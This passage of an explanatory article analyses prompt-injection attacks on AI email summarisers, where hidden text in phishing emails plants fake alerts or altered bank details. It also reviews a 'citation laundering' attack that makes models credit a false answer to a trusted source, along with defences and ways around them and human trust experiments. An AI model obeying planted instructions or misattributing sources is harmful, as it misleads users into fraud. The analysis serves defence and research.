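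Figueroa also suggests that assistants visually separate their own text from quoted source material and offer an explanation of why a particular line appears in a summary. The explanation would have to come from the software's records rather than the model, and it would have to include the hidden text.

### Hidden text in real phishing emails

The attacks on Gemini, Copilot, ChatGPT and Forcepoint's summariser were all demonstrations by researchers. When Microsoft published the Copilot flaw, the American cybersecurity agency CISA recorded exploitation of the flaw as "none", according to GCVE (2026). The Hacker News described the ChatGPT attack as a hypothetical scenario.

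The best evidence of real attempts comes from Barracuda, whose *Threat Spotlight* (2025) claimed in July 2025 that the company's analysts had found malicious prompts inside benign-looking emails. On 7 October 2026 the company described a specific campaign, which Mascellino (2026) covered in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*. The email resembled internal correspondence, with the same mailbox as sender and recipient, and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that judge senders by reputation. It contained a password-protected attachment for the recipient, with the password in the message, and hidden instructions for the assistant. If the recipient overlooked the email, the assistant might describe it as legitimate or urgent in a summary and so prompt them to open it.

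Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino describes the effect on summaries only as a possibility. So someone has sent such emails, but it is not known whether any assistant followed their instructions. Barracuda's real-world examples also include an invoice email, nearly the same as the clerk's situation, in which a hidden block told the assistant to add a false priority action changing a supplier's payment details. The account doesn't identify a victim or indicate whether the attempt worked.

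Hidden text in general is far more common, but most of it is not aimed at summarisers. Barracuda has counted more than a million phishing emails that contain large amounts of invisible, innocent text, according to Cyber Daily's *Barracuda warns of AI-era resurgence in 'text salting' phishing attacks* (2026). The senders add it to get past spam filters, including those that use AI. IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks* describes phishing emails that hid an Adidas newsletter and an entire romance novel. The researchers at Sublime Security who found these had not seen the trick work. These cases show that criminals already know how to put text in an email where software will read it and people will not, though they don't show that criminals are attacking summaries. Criminals could hide instructions to a summariser in much the same way.

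Wilson's assessment seems fair. Attackers are experimenting, and people in underground communities discuss and sell tools for this, but he had not seen evidence of a routine, large-scale email attack. A poisoned summary would be hard to notice afterwards, because the victim would remember a warning from Copilot and an investigator who opened the email in Outlook would find nothing suspicious in it. A lack of reported cases is therefore weaker evidence that attacks are rare than it would be for ordinary phishing.

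### The evidence for trust transfer

Whether these attacks are more dangerous than ordinary phishing depends on trust transfer, which is how much more readers believe outside text when it appears in the assistant's answer. Permiso calls this the real risk, arguing that people have learned to be suspicious of a warning at the bottom of an email but lower their guard when the same warning appears in a tidy Copilot panel. In *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface* (2026), Underhill reported Ahmeti's comment that the most interesting finding was "how much more convincing the output became" inside the assistant. Seven months later, Raines also said that people have learned to distrust emails but not their AI assistants.

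These are the judgements of experienced people rather than measurements. Permiso tested Copilot but did not test users. The researcher who found the output convincing already knew it was fake and works for a company that sells security products. Microsoft's phrase "authoritative-looking" describes how the message appears and is not an estimate of how many people would click.

There are good reasons to expect some effect. A summary removes most of the clues that people use to recognise phishing, such as a strange sender address, clumsy layout or bad spelling. The model rewrites the lure in fluent prose or puts it under a neat heading, in a part of the screen that normally contains only the assistant's work. A false alert about a Microsoft account is also more plausible in a Microsoft product than in an email from an unknown company.

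But users may not act on a security alert that appears in an email summary. They asked for a summary of the email, so they may assume that everything in it, including the alert, came from the email. In Outlook, the sender's name is still on the screen. Some readers will also notice that a security warning is out of place at the end of a summary about an invoice. Permiso itself concedes that people have ignored scary warnings in emails for decades, and they might ignore them in summaries too.

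The altered invoice works if the reader trusts the assistant to copy a figure correctly, which it usually does. The reader doesn't also have to believe that Microsoft is speaking. This seems a safer assumption for an attacker, since checking every figure would defeat the purpose of a summary. John Bambenek, a security consultant, told ReversingLabs that a summariser lets people act on the summary rather than the message itself. If so, the attack can succeed with busy readers even if they have no special faith in AI.

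An experiment could settle much of this by showing one group a lure in an email and another group the same lure in an assistant's summary of that email, then comparing how many people in each group click. If more people clicked in the summary group, they might trust the assistant more, or they might simply lack the clues that the email would have given them. To tell which, a third group could see the summary with the sender's address beside the suspicious line. If clicks fell back to the level of the email group, the missing clues would be the main problem, and a label could largely solve it. If clicks stayed high, readers would be trusting the assistant even when they could see that a stranger had written the line, and a label would not be enough. Experiments on citations and trust address the related question of whether adding sources to an answer makes people believe it.

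## CiteShade: a false answer credited to a trusted source

In September 2026, Guo published measurements of an attack called CiteShade, tested on small models in a laboratory. It is similar to the Copilot bank-details attack, for which Bargury's team gave no success rate. The strongest version of CiteShade uses a planted claim in ordinary prose and gives the model no instructions.

### What the attacker controls

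The attacker controls exactly one of the documents the search returns. They can write anything in it, but they cannot change the question, the model, the search software, the developer's instructions or the other documents. At least one other document supports the correct answer and stays in the model's context throughout.

For each question, the attacker chooses a false answer and a trusted source to credit it to. The source is relevant to the question but contains no evidence for the false answer. In Guo's test questions, the source always supports the correct answer, so it is the document a careful reader would consult.

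The attack succeeds only if the search returns the attacker's document (retrieval), the model gives the false answer despite the competing evidence (generation), and the model attaches the trusted source's marker to that answer (citation). Earlier attacks on retrieval systems needed only the first two. The third is difficult because text that leads a model to give a false answer does not, by itself, lead it to cite the trusted source.

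Most of the experiments skip the search and give the model a fixed set of three documents. In the one test of retrieval, Guo added the attack documents to a collection of about 500 and ran an ordinary search tool, which returned them in the first five results 97% of the time. A company mailbox would contain far more documents that could fill those places.

### Measuring which source caused the answer

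Guo's deletion test compares the probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers with and without a source. The influence of source i is:

Δ(i) = KL( P(answer | question, all sources) ‖ P(answer | question, all sources except i) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For each possible answer, it multiplies the probability with all the sources by the natural logarithm of the ratio of that probability to the probability with the source deleted, then adds up the results. It is zero when deleting the source doesn't change the probabilities. Since a model writes one token at a time, Guo calculates the divergence at each position in the answer, excluding citation markers, and adds up the values.

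The causal citation gap then compares the most influential source with the cited one:

gap = (largest Δ of any source) − Δ(cited source)

A gap of zero means that no source had more influence than the cited one.

Suppose the clerk's assistant has three sources. An old invoice and the supplier file both give Harrow Paper's account number as 4417, but the attacker's email gives 9082. The assistant answers "9082" and cites the supplier file. The probabilities below are invented and, for simplicity, cover only these two numbers.

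| Source removed | Probability of 9082 | Probability of 4417 | Influence of the removed source |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | |
| Old invoice | 85% | 15% | 0.01 |
| Supplier file | 90% | 10% | 0.04 |
| Attacker's email | 2% | 98% | 2.63 |

For the email, the sum is 0.80 × ln(0.80/0.02) + 0.20 × ln(0.20/0.98), or 2.63. The gap is 2.63 − 0.04 = 2.59, so the answer credits a source that had almost no effect on it.

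Guo defines citation laundering as an answer that meets four requirements:

1. It contains the attacker's false answer.
2. It cites the trusted source.
3. The trusted source does not support the false answer.
4. Δ(attacker's source) > Δ(i) for every other source i.

The clerk's answer meets all four. If the assistant had cited the email instead, the gap would have been zero and there would have been no laundering.

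Deleting one source at a time is a poor way to measure influence when two sources contain the same fact. If the attacker had sent two emails with the number 9082, removing either would leave the other in place, so both would seem to have little influence. Likewise, when the invoice and the supplier file both support the correct number, 4417, removing either may change little, and chance may decide which has the larger measured influence.

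### How often the attack worked

Guo tested six open-weight models (ones anyone can download and run) with roughly two to eight billion parameters each. The test used 100 questions from each of two public sets, MultiModalQA and HotpotQA. The questions require combining facts from several sources, for instance to say whether two film directors had the same nationality.

The paper describes the model Qwen2.5-VL-3B in the most detail. On MultiModalQA, it gave the attacker's answer to 1 of 100 questions without an attack and to 68 with the strongest attack. In 13 of those 68, it also cited the chosen trusted source, which meets the first three requirements for laundering. Only 5 also met the fourth, that the attacker's source had the most influence. Because these counts are small, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 8% to 21% for meeting the first three requirements and 2% to 11%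 for meeting all four.

The attack changed this model's answers but not how often it cited the trusted source, which was 25% with or without the attack. If the false answers and those citations were unrelated, they would appear together in about 17% of cases (68% of 25%), slightly more than the 13% that Guo measured. So the attacker mostly replaced the answer and benefited from citations that the model often gives anyway.

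The 13% probably understates how often a reader would see a false answer beside a genuine source, because it counts only citations to the one source the attacker chose in advance. Guo notes that when the attack failed at this step, the model typically cited the genuine evidence it would have cited anyway. A clerk who saw 9082 credited to the old invoice would be misled just as badly.

The 5% figure is harder to interpret. In 7 of the 13 cases, the trusted source had the most influence, and Guo treats those citations as honest. But the trusted source contained no evidence for the false answer, so it can hardly have supplied it. The measure covers the wording of the whole answer, and a source can affect that wording without supplying the key fact. Guo acknowledges this and suggests measuring influence on the factual content alone.

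A second measure in the paper comes closer to this by recording how much less likely the false answer becomes when a source is removed. The printed formula subtracts in the wrong order, which would reverse the sign. The attacker's source had the most influence by this measure in every case tested, and the abstract bases its claim that this source always drove the answer on that result. But those tests covered 20 successes for each of five simpler attacks and left out the strongest one. The 13% figure is therefore more useful for judging the danger to readers.

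The results varied widely between models. This table gives the MultiModalQA results, ordered by how often each model cited the trusted source without an attack.

| Model | Cites the trusted source, no attack | Gives the false answer, attack without instructions | Laundering, attack without instructions | Laundering, attack with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 1% | 48% | 0% | 1% |
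| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 25% | 68% | 13% | 13% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 36% | 85% | 64% | 84% |
| Phi-4-mini | 41% | 88% | 27% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60% | 80% | 9% | 47% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 91% | 30% | 32% |

The laundering rates in the table do not apply the causal requirement. Google's Gemma-4-E4B had the highest rate, 84% when the attacker's document contained explicit instructions and 64% when it did not. The attack did redirect this model's citations. Without instructions, it raised the share of answers citing the trusted source from 36% to 69%.

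The HotpotQA figures need to be corrected for errors that occur without an attack. Five of the six models appeared to give the attacker's answer to between 11 and 14 questions when there was no attack. This may be partly because the scoring counts any answer that contains the attacker's text, and a word as short as "no" can appear by chance. Qwen3-8B's laundering rate was 19% under attack, only six points above its 13% without one.

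### Source order and the tendency to cite

A source's place in the list affects how often the model cites it. Without an attack, Qwen2.5-VL-3B cited the first source in 6% of answers, the second in 25% and the third in 20%. For the main results, Guo placed the trusted source second and the attacker's third. When the trusted source came first instead, laundering fell from 13% to 3% for the attack with instructions and from 6% to 2% for a one-sentence false claim.

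Guo attributes this to the model's citation habits, but the false answers also became less common, falling from 48% to 27% for the one-sentence claim. Some of the difference therefore exists because the attacker's document is more persuasive in one position than in another. Under the threat model, the attacker also cannot reorder the sources to get the favourable order, though Guo suggests that they may influence it indirectly, for example through a document's title or date.

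The paper's broadest conclusion is that models that cite more readily are more vulnerable, so the models most useful for checking answers are also the most exposed. The evidence is weak. Qwen2-VL-2B hardly ever wrote a citation in the standard format and was almost immune, which fits the conclusion, but the pattern does not hold among the other five models. Gemma was the most exposed but cited the trusted source less often than three of the others, while Qwen3-8B cited it often and had a low laundering rate unless the attacker gave instructions. For the attack without instructions, the rank correlation between citing and laundering is about 0.4 on MultiModalQA and 0.3 on HotpotQA, which is too low to establish a trend among six models. Gemma's tendency to follow instructions may matter more than how often it cites.

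Asking for more citations seems to increase the risk. When the prompt required a citation for every claim, the laundering rate for the attack with instructions rose from 13% to 29% on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Requiring a citation after every sentence gives an attacker more chances to obtain a misleading one.

### Why a model can credit a source it did not use

Researchers had already found that models cite sources they did not use, even without an attacker. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the source both supports the statement and helped to cause it. A model may instead know the answer from training and then cite whichever document seems to fit, which they call post-rationalisation. They copied short pieces of an answer by Cohere's Command R+ into other documents and asked the model the same question again.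 It cited the altered document in 57% of cases where that document was relevant but previously uncited.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with better controls on a smaller model and found a much lower rate. In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added four words from that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article was still available.

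This happened for about 14% of claims on two question sets drawn from Wikipedia, 9% on a third and 3% on a set of web pages. Three search agents that other researchers had trained to find correct answers did no better than the model they started from. Khan and Bhuyan concede that in some of these cases the model may simply have been following its instruction to cite the passages. After the change, for example, the cartoon summary did contain the words of the answer.

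This habit should make laundering harder, because the attacker's document is the one that contains the words of the false answer. It may explain why, in Guo's tests, a persuasive document on its own produced the false answer to 55% of questions but laundering in only 1%. The laundering rate reached 13% only when the document also mentioned the trusted source and that source was in a favourable position.

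The attacker may also benefit from including a name from the question in the document. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied what makes Llama-3.1-8B add a citation. They ran the same question with a relevant document and an irrelevant one, then copied parts of the model's internal state from one run into the other to see which parts changed whether it added a citation. The result depended heavily on whether a name in the question also appeared in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer mattered less than they had expected.

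If other models work the same way, they could cite a trusted file about Harrow Paper because it mentions Harrow, whatever account number the answer gives. But van Dort and Heuss studied one model with one document at a time. They also did not map the process that produces the answer, so they cannot say how much it overlaps with the process that produces the citation.

Asking the model which source it relied on does not solve the problem either. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B about nine documents on each of 200 controversial questions and asked which one, if removed, would change its decision the most. Deleting the documents one at a time showed that the model was right on only 26% of questions, compared with about 11% for guessing.

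### Perplexity filters and support checks

One possible defence removes documents with high perplexity before the model reads them. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, and clumsy attack text often scores high. Guo's one-sentence templates scored between 23 and 183, against 10.3 for clean text, so a filter would catch them easily. But the fluent documents scored between 12.2 and 14.7, within the range Guo gives for ordinary text. A filter strict enough to remove them would also remove legitimate documents.

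A support check tests whether each source cited in the finished answer supports the claim beside it. Guo used a second language model as the checker. It rejected 12 of the 13 laundered citations from the attack with instructions and 11 of the 13 from the attack without instructions. But it also rejected 29 of 49 citations (59%) in answers produced without an attack, which Guo considers far too many for practical use.

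Guo's paper defines a laundered citation as one whose source does not support the answer, so a perfect support check would reject every laundered citation without reading the attacker's document. In the clerk's case, it would only need to compare the 9082 in the answer with the 4417 in the supplier file. Guo also argues that a support check cannot work even in principle, because it covers only the cited source and the attacker's text is somewhere else, but that does not follow from the paper's definition.

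The argument is right only that a failed check does not show whether the cause was an attack or an ordinary mistake, and does not identify the attacker's email. But the clerk just needs a warning that the file does not support the number.

The practical objection is the false alarms, but the 59% figure may overstate them. Guo does not report having people judge whether the 49 citations were sound, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered only 46% of the questions correctly without an attack, so some of the rejected citations may have been unsound. The errors were also concentrated in sentences that only say where information came from and contain no fact to check. Skipping those sentences would give an attacker a way around the check, but software could instead combine each one with the claim it refers to.

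Other strict checkers have the same fault. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared five checkers on scientific claims that people had already labelled.

| Checker | Supported claims it accepts | Unsupported claims it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's checker | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
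| RAGAS | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 97% |

Guo's checker, which accepted 41% of clean citations, resembles the strict ones in this table. A developer can reduce false alarms by choosing a more lenient checker, but it will let more unsupported claims through.

The best current systems strike a better balance between the two rates in the table above. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) tested their company's checker on 29,320 claims from eleven datasets. It scored 79.5% on balanced accuracy, the average of those two rates, about level with the best published rival. Two of the models inside it, used alone, each accepted about 89% of supported claims and rejected about 67% of unsupported ones. The system also has a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in its source, which is the check the clerk needs.

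These averages may not hold for a particular company's documents. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, tested eight automatic scorers and found none that was reliably near the best on every dataset. One separated supported from unsupported answers well on short factual claims but did little better than guessing on a set of long answers. In legal work, a check reported in *GANDR* (2026) flagged 87.5% of the claims that two law-trained annotators had questioned, and about 80% of the claims it flagged were among those. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found that giving a checker the cited page helped it catch more bad legal citations but raised its false alarm rate by 1 to 25 percentage points.

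Some systems try to repair a citation that fails the check. Goo and colleagues' system looks for another retrieved passage that supports the claim and, if it finds one, moves the citation there. In a laundering attack, that passage would probably be the attacker's document. The clerk would then see 9082 credited more accurately, to an outside email, but the false number would now pass the support check.

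### The deletion test as a defence

Guo's defence uses the causal citation gap. Software reruns the model without each source in turn, calculates the gap, and flags the answer if it exceeds a threshold set on clean answers. The software then removes the most influential source and has the model answer again. In the clerk's case, that would remove the attacker's email, and the new answer would probably be 4417.

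On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, this reduced laundering from 13% to 3% for the attack with instructions, with false alarms on 6% of cited answers. For the attack without instructions, it reduced laundering from 13% to 7%, with false alarms on 15%. Accuracy on clean questions did not fall, and it recovered the correct answer in about 40% of flagged cases.

The test caught 6 of the 13 laundered answers from the attack without instructions. It appears to have missed the 7 in which the trusted source had the most influence, since their gap was zero. The support check detected this attack better, rejecting 11 of the same 13, but it raised far more false alarms.

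Even a 15% false-flag rate would be high in a product where attacks are rare. Suppose an assistant gives 100,000 cited answers and 100 of them are laundered. At these rates, the test would catch 46 and wrongly flag about 15,000 others. Because the software responds to a flag by answering again rather than alarming the user, the false flags would mainly use extra computing time, but a security team could learn very little from a flag.

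The deletion test did much worse on models that cite readily. It assumes that a model normally cites the source that caused its answer, but Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini often cited a source that was not the most influential one, so even their clean answers had large gaps. A threshold high enough to allow for these gaps caught no laundering, while a threshold of zero flagged between 28% and 45% of honest answers.

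Guo also tested an attacker who knows about the defence. This attacker's document quotes the trusted source, which gives that source real influence over the answer. Laundering rose from 13% to 21% without the defence and from 7% to 12% with it, so the informed attacker did almost as well against the defence as the original attacker did without it. Guo did not try this attack against the support check, but an accurate checker should still find the wrong account number, because quoting the supplier file in an email does not change the file.

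### Larger models and longer source lists

Guo did not attack a live product, and the assistants that most people use run on much larger models with more sources. With three documents, the attacker supplies a third of the evidence. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) found an average of 10.5 sources listed per answer, about seven of them cited in the text. In a longer list, the attacker's document has more competition, and the model is less likely to cite any one chosen source. But most attackers would be content with a citation to any source the reader trusts, and a longer list includes more of those. The deletion test also requires more runs of the model, eleven with ten sources compared with four with three. It may become less accurate too, because more of the sources will repeat one another.

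Larger models may be harder to persuade. Naphade found that evidence changed their answers less, shifting Llama-3.1-70B's answers about a tenth as far as those of an eight-billion-parameter model. This doesn't make their citations more trustworthy. In *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), a study of scientific question answering, GPT-5.5 wrote highly relevant answers but scored only 0.417 out of 1 on whether the cited documents supported them. The study concludes that the model answered mostly from its own knowledge. The scoring method, RAGAS, may account for part of the low score, since the version Goo and colleagues tested rejected most supported claims.

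Some evidence suggests that surface matching also affects the citations of commercial models. *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?* (2026) analysed two million citations and found that the best predictor of how often a model cited a page was how closely the page's content matched users' prompts. This is a correlation, and a page that matches the question is often a good source. But an attacker can write text that matches a likely question, as Bargury's team did when they worded their email like an employee's question.

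A larger model's knowledge protects it only on subjects it learned about in training. Guo's questions concern actors, films and other public facts, so a model that learned the right answer can resist a false document. No model learned Harrow Paper's account number in training, so for the clerk's question, even the largest model has to choose between the supplier file and the attacker's email based only on their contents and what the software reports about their origins.

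## Two experiments on whether citations make people trust an answer

A laundered citation helps an attacker only if it makes readers more willing to believe the answer. In the spring of 2024, two American teams separately tested whether citations have that effect. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and rate the answers. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed ready-made search answers to 4,927 people. Both teams conclude that citations raise trust even when the citations are bad. They have fairly good evidence that citations raise trust, though the effect is small, but their evidence about bad citations is much weaker than they suggest in their abstracts.

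Both teams measured stated trust, which is how far people say they believe an answer. This differs from reliance, which is whether people adopt the answer or act on it, and from accuracy, which is whether they end up with the right answer. The clerk could rate an answer eight out of ten and still phone Harrow Paper before paying, or rate it five and pay anyway because the invoice is overdue. Reliance does no harm when the assistant gives the genuine account number. The danger is in relying on a wrong answer, which researchers call overreliance.

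### Zero, one or five citations

In Ding and colleagues' experiment, each participant typed in ten questions. The researchers' website sent each question to ChatGPT, cut the answer to three sentences, and displayed it with zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's randomly assigned group. Each citation was only a number, and hovering over it displayed a web address. The participant then rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

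Of the 197 people who saw citations, 110 got ones the researchers call valid, which were the top results of a Google search for the text of the answer. The other 87 got random ones, taken from other participants' questions. Even the valid citations could not have been causal sources, because the software found them after ChatGPT had written the answer. The researchers also don't report checking that the pages supported the answers.

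Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The gain of about 0.4 points is less than a fifth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much ratings vary. The difference between one citation and five could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that a single citation may be enough to satisfy people. That would help an attacker like Bargury, whose planted email told Copilot to give exactly one citation.

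### The claim about random citations

According to the abstract, the increase in trust "held true even when the citations were random". In the paper's main regression, which adjusts for age, education and other traits, trust is 0.39 points higher when an answer has a citation, but that increase is 0.27 points smaller if the citation is random. At face value, answers with random citations therefore score 0.13 points higher than answers with none. The researchers do not report whether a difference that small could be chance.

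Their only direct comparison of random citations with none is limited to answers whose citations participants had checked. Those answers averaged 7.55, slightly below the 7.73 for answers without citations, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.38). This result does not support the claim in the abstract, but it does not refute it either, because people who checked had seen the irrelevant address and many may have been suspicious already. A fair test would compare all the answers with random citations to all the answers with none. The conference version, *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, repeats the claim without adding that test, though the team has published the data needed to run it.

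The finding that people trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones is also doubtful. Participants could tell the two apart only by moving the mouse over the citation number, and they did so for fewer than one answer in ten. Those checked answers would each have had to lose nearly three points to lower the average by 0.27 points, but the checked answers with random citations averaged only about 0.6 points below cited answers in general. People who discovered a random citation might have trusted all the later answers less, but the researchers looked for such a drop and found no significant one. The most likely explanation is that the 87 people who got random citations happened to be slightly less trusting than the 110 who got valid ones.

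### Why people who checked trusted less

Participants checked citations on 193 (9.8%) of the 1,976 answers that had them. About 42% of the people who saw citations checked at least once. Checking was more common with five citations (59 of 101 people) than with one (24 of 96).

This is a loose definition of checking, because moving the mouse over a number showed only the page's address, not its contents. People probably read the source for an even smaller share of answers. The mouse can also cross a number by accident, which is more likely when there are five of them.

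Participants gave lower ratings to the answers they checked. They decided for themselves when to check, so the experiment shows only a correlation, although the abstract's wording, "a significant decrease in trust when participants checked the citations", suggests that checking reduced their trust. Someone who already doubted an answer had more reason to look at its source and would have rated it lower anyway. The researchers predicted this, drawing on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. A difficult question could also have caused both the low rating and the check. In the random group, checking may have reduced some people's trust by showing them an irrelevant address. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to choose at random which participants check.

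### Valid and invalid links in search answers

Li and Aral showed participants the answers Google's AI search had given to nine questions on topics such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. They randomly assigned each participant to one of six versions of the display. To test the effect of citations, they compared 785 people who saw the answers with clickable links to 814 who saw the same answers without them. After each answer, participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy it was on seven-point scales, and Li and Aral averaged these ratings into one trust score. Participants also rated how willing they would be to share the answer with a friend.

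Links raised trust by 0.09 points and willingness to share by 0.12, both less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Colouring the less certain statements lowered trust by 0.16 points.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than it first appears. Li and Aral's main regression treats each rating as independent, although every participant gave nine and a trusting person tends to rate everything highly. They also randomly reassigned participants to groups 500 times and counted how often an effect as large appeared by chance, which should largely avoid this problem. In that test, the p-value for trust rose from below 0.001 to 0.030, and the p-value for sharing rose to 0.044. Ding and colleagues' regression has the same weakness, and they report no such test. If the correction were as large in their data, the effect of having a citation would barely remain significant, and the penalty for a random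 citation would no longer be significant.

To test whether a link's validity matters, Li and Aral created bad links for seven of the nine questions. Five were broken and two led to irrelevant pages. Each participant saw three of these bad links, chosen at random. With a bad link, trust was 0.02 points lower and willingness to share was 0.01 points lower, but neither difference was significant.

Li and Aral conclude that references increase trust "even when they are hallucinated, invalid or broken". But they replaced only one link in each answer, so a participant could have opened a good link, found what they expected and never reached the bad one. No group saw answers with only bad links. The benefit of links was also so small that the results are compatible with one bad link cancelling about half of it.

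It is also unclear how many participants opened the bad link, because Li and Aral did not report which links people opened. They counted clicks on the whole page, including those on the rating scales. Participants shown links spent about six seconds longer on each question. They spent the most time on the first question, but those whose first answer had a bad link did not rate that answer significantly lower.

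One of the two questions whose answers Li and Aral left unaltered is closer to the case of a planted claim. Asked about government policy to fight inflation, Google's AI had included measures against deflation, such as cutting taxes, and cited an article about how governments fight deflation. Links significantly raised both trust in this partly wrong answer and willingness to share it, which happened on only two other questions. The other unaltered answer, about vaccines, misstated its source, and links had no significant effect. Two questions are too few to support a firm conclusion, but unlike the seven altered ones, they test a false answer with a real source that does not support it.

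In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) repeat the conclusion about incorrect links, still citing the 2025 preprint rather than a journal version. They also stress that links raised trust more among people with less education and people outside the technology industry.

### Sources and reliance on wrong answers

Higher trust ratings would matter less if sources also helped people catch mistakes. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether they do with 308 people and a fictional assistant called Theta. Each participant saw Theta's answer to each of eight hard yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, before giving their own. Participants did not know that Theta was wrong half the time. Some answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with three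 clickable sources, some with both and some with neither. The researchers measured reliance by whether participants' final answers matched Theta's, and asked participants how confident they were in their final answers.

| Theta's answer | Explanation? | Agreed, no sources | Agreed, with sources | Confidence (1–7), no sources | Confidence (1–7), with sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | No | 67.2% | 73.4% | 4.55 | 5.50 |
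| Correct | Yes | 78.2% | 79.9% | 5.26 | 5.83 |
| Wrong | No | 78.2% | 68.2% | 4.92 | 5.43 |
| Wrong | Yes | 82.8% | 76.9% | 5.47 | 5.61 |

Sources made people agree more often with correct answers and less often with wrong ones. When answers came without explanations, sources raised participants' accuracy from 44.5% to 52.6%. The benefit was smaller when answers included explanations, as real assistants' answers nearly always do. Even with sources, people who saw explanations agreed with 77% of the wrong answers. Agreement with wrong answers was high in all conditions because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

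Participants also became more confident when they saw sources, even when Theta was wrong. They were rating confidence in their own final answer, so the increase was justified for those who had corrected Theta's mistake, but most had not. Participants also rated Theta's wrong answers as better justified when it gave sources. When the answers came without explanations, that rating rose from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7, while agreement with the same answers fell by ten percentage points. A higher trust rating, like those in the other two experiments, therefore does not show that people were more likely to act on a false answer.

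The benefit seems to have come mainly from people who opened the sources. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on one, and 45 clicked every time they could. When Theta was wrong, participants got the right answer about 20% of the time if they had no sources, 24% if they had sources but did not click, and still only 37% if they clicked. As with Ding and colleagues' checks, people chose whether to click, so part of the gap may be because careful people were more likely to do so.

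In an earlier study by the same team, 16 people used ChatGPT on a video call with a researcher and talked through what they were doing. They clicked on sources 64% of the time, compared with 26% in the online experiment. People may check more when someone is watching, so neither figure is a good guide to ordinary use. There are field data on how often people click in ordinary use.

### Related experiments from 2026

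Researchers published related experiments in 2026, though none exactly repeats these. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed people pairs of answers, asked which they trusted, and asked again after adding one of several kinds of explanation. Source attribution raised trust the most, but only for factual or technical questions, and people largely ignored it on subjective ones. Their judgments also did not always match the quality of the answers. If the difference between factual and subjective questions holds more widely, the clerk's question is the kind where a citation has the most influence, because an account number is a fact.

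*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) supports Kim and colleagues' more hopeful result. In two online experiments on a data-analysis chatbot, citations tended to make correct claims seem more accurate and incorrect ones less so. The citations opened a small window with the steps and results of the analysis, so readers could see a mistake without leaving the answer, which is much easier than opening a web page and searching it for one fact. In its review of earlier work, *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) also notes that people who check sources judge answers better, but that many people do not check.

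### What this means for a planted claim

Neither experiment exposed participants to an attacker. Kim and colleagues came closest, because they wrote Theta's wrong answers by asking ChatGPT to argue for them. But the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, and were not chosen to deceive anyone. The researchers warn that junk sources could make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

Their experiment therefore resembles citation laundering, as when the clerk's assistant cites the supplier file as the source of 9082. The results suggest that such a citation would lead some clerks to discover the fraud, mainly those who open the file, while making the others more confident. It is impossible to say how many would fall into each group, because the participants were answering trivia for a small fixed payment, and a clerk about to transfer a company's money might check more carefully or be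 too busy to check at all.

The trust experiments suggest that a citation would add little to people's existing trust in an answer. Ding and colleagues' participants rated their trust in answers without citations at 7.7 out of 10, so an attacker may succeed without one. But the citations those participants saw were only numbers, and Li and Aral's participants saw links to public web pages. Neither team tested a citation that names a file the reader knows or wrote, as in the attack on Copilot. A familiar name might raise trust far more than a number does. The experiments also don't show whether readers would notice an unfamiliar source if its name were in plain view, because Ding and colleagues' participants had to hover over a citation to see even the source's address.

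Some readers might reject an answer if the attacker removes its citation. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 29 participants wrote that they had rejected answers for lacking sources, and one called missing links "a red flag". An attacker who can control the citation may therefore do better to point it at a trusted file than to remove it.

None of the experiments tested a source that the attacker had written. When Theta's answer conflicted with its sources, 45 participants wrote that they had followed the sources. One explained, "I trusted the information in the links more than I trusted Theta's answer." Trusting the sources would protect a clerk if the citation led to the supplier file, but not if it led to the attacker's email.

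## How often people open the sources, and what they would find

In ordinary Google searches, people open cited sources even less often than they did in the experiments. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, recorded the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. Of their 68,879 different Google searches, 12,593 (18%) produced an AI Overview, the AI-written summary that Google displays above its ordinary results. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of their visits to pages with an AI Overview (*Google users are less likely to click on links*, 2025).

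### How Pew counted the clicks

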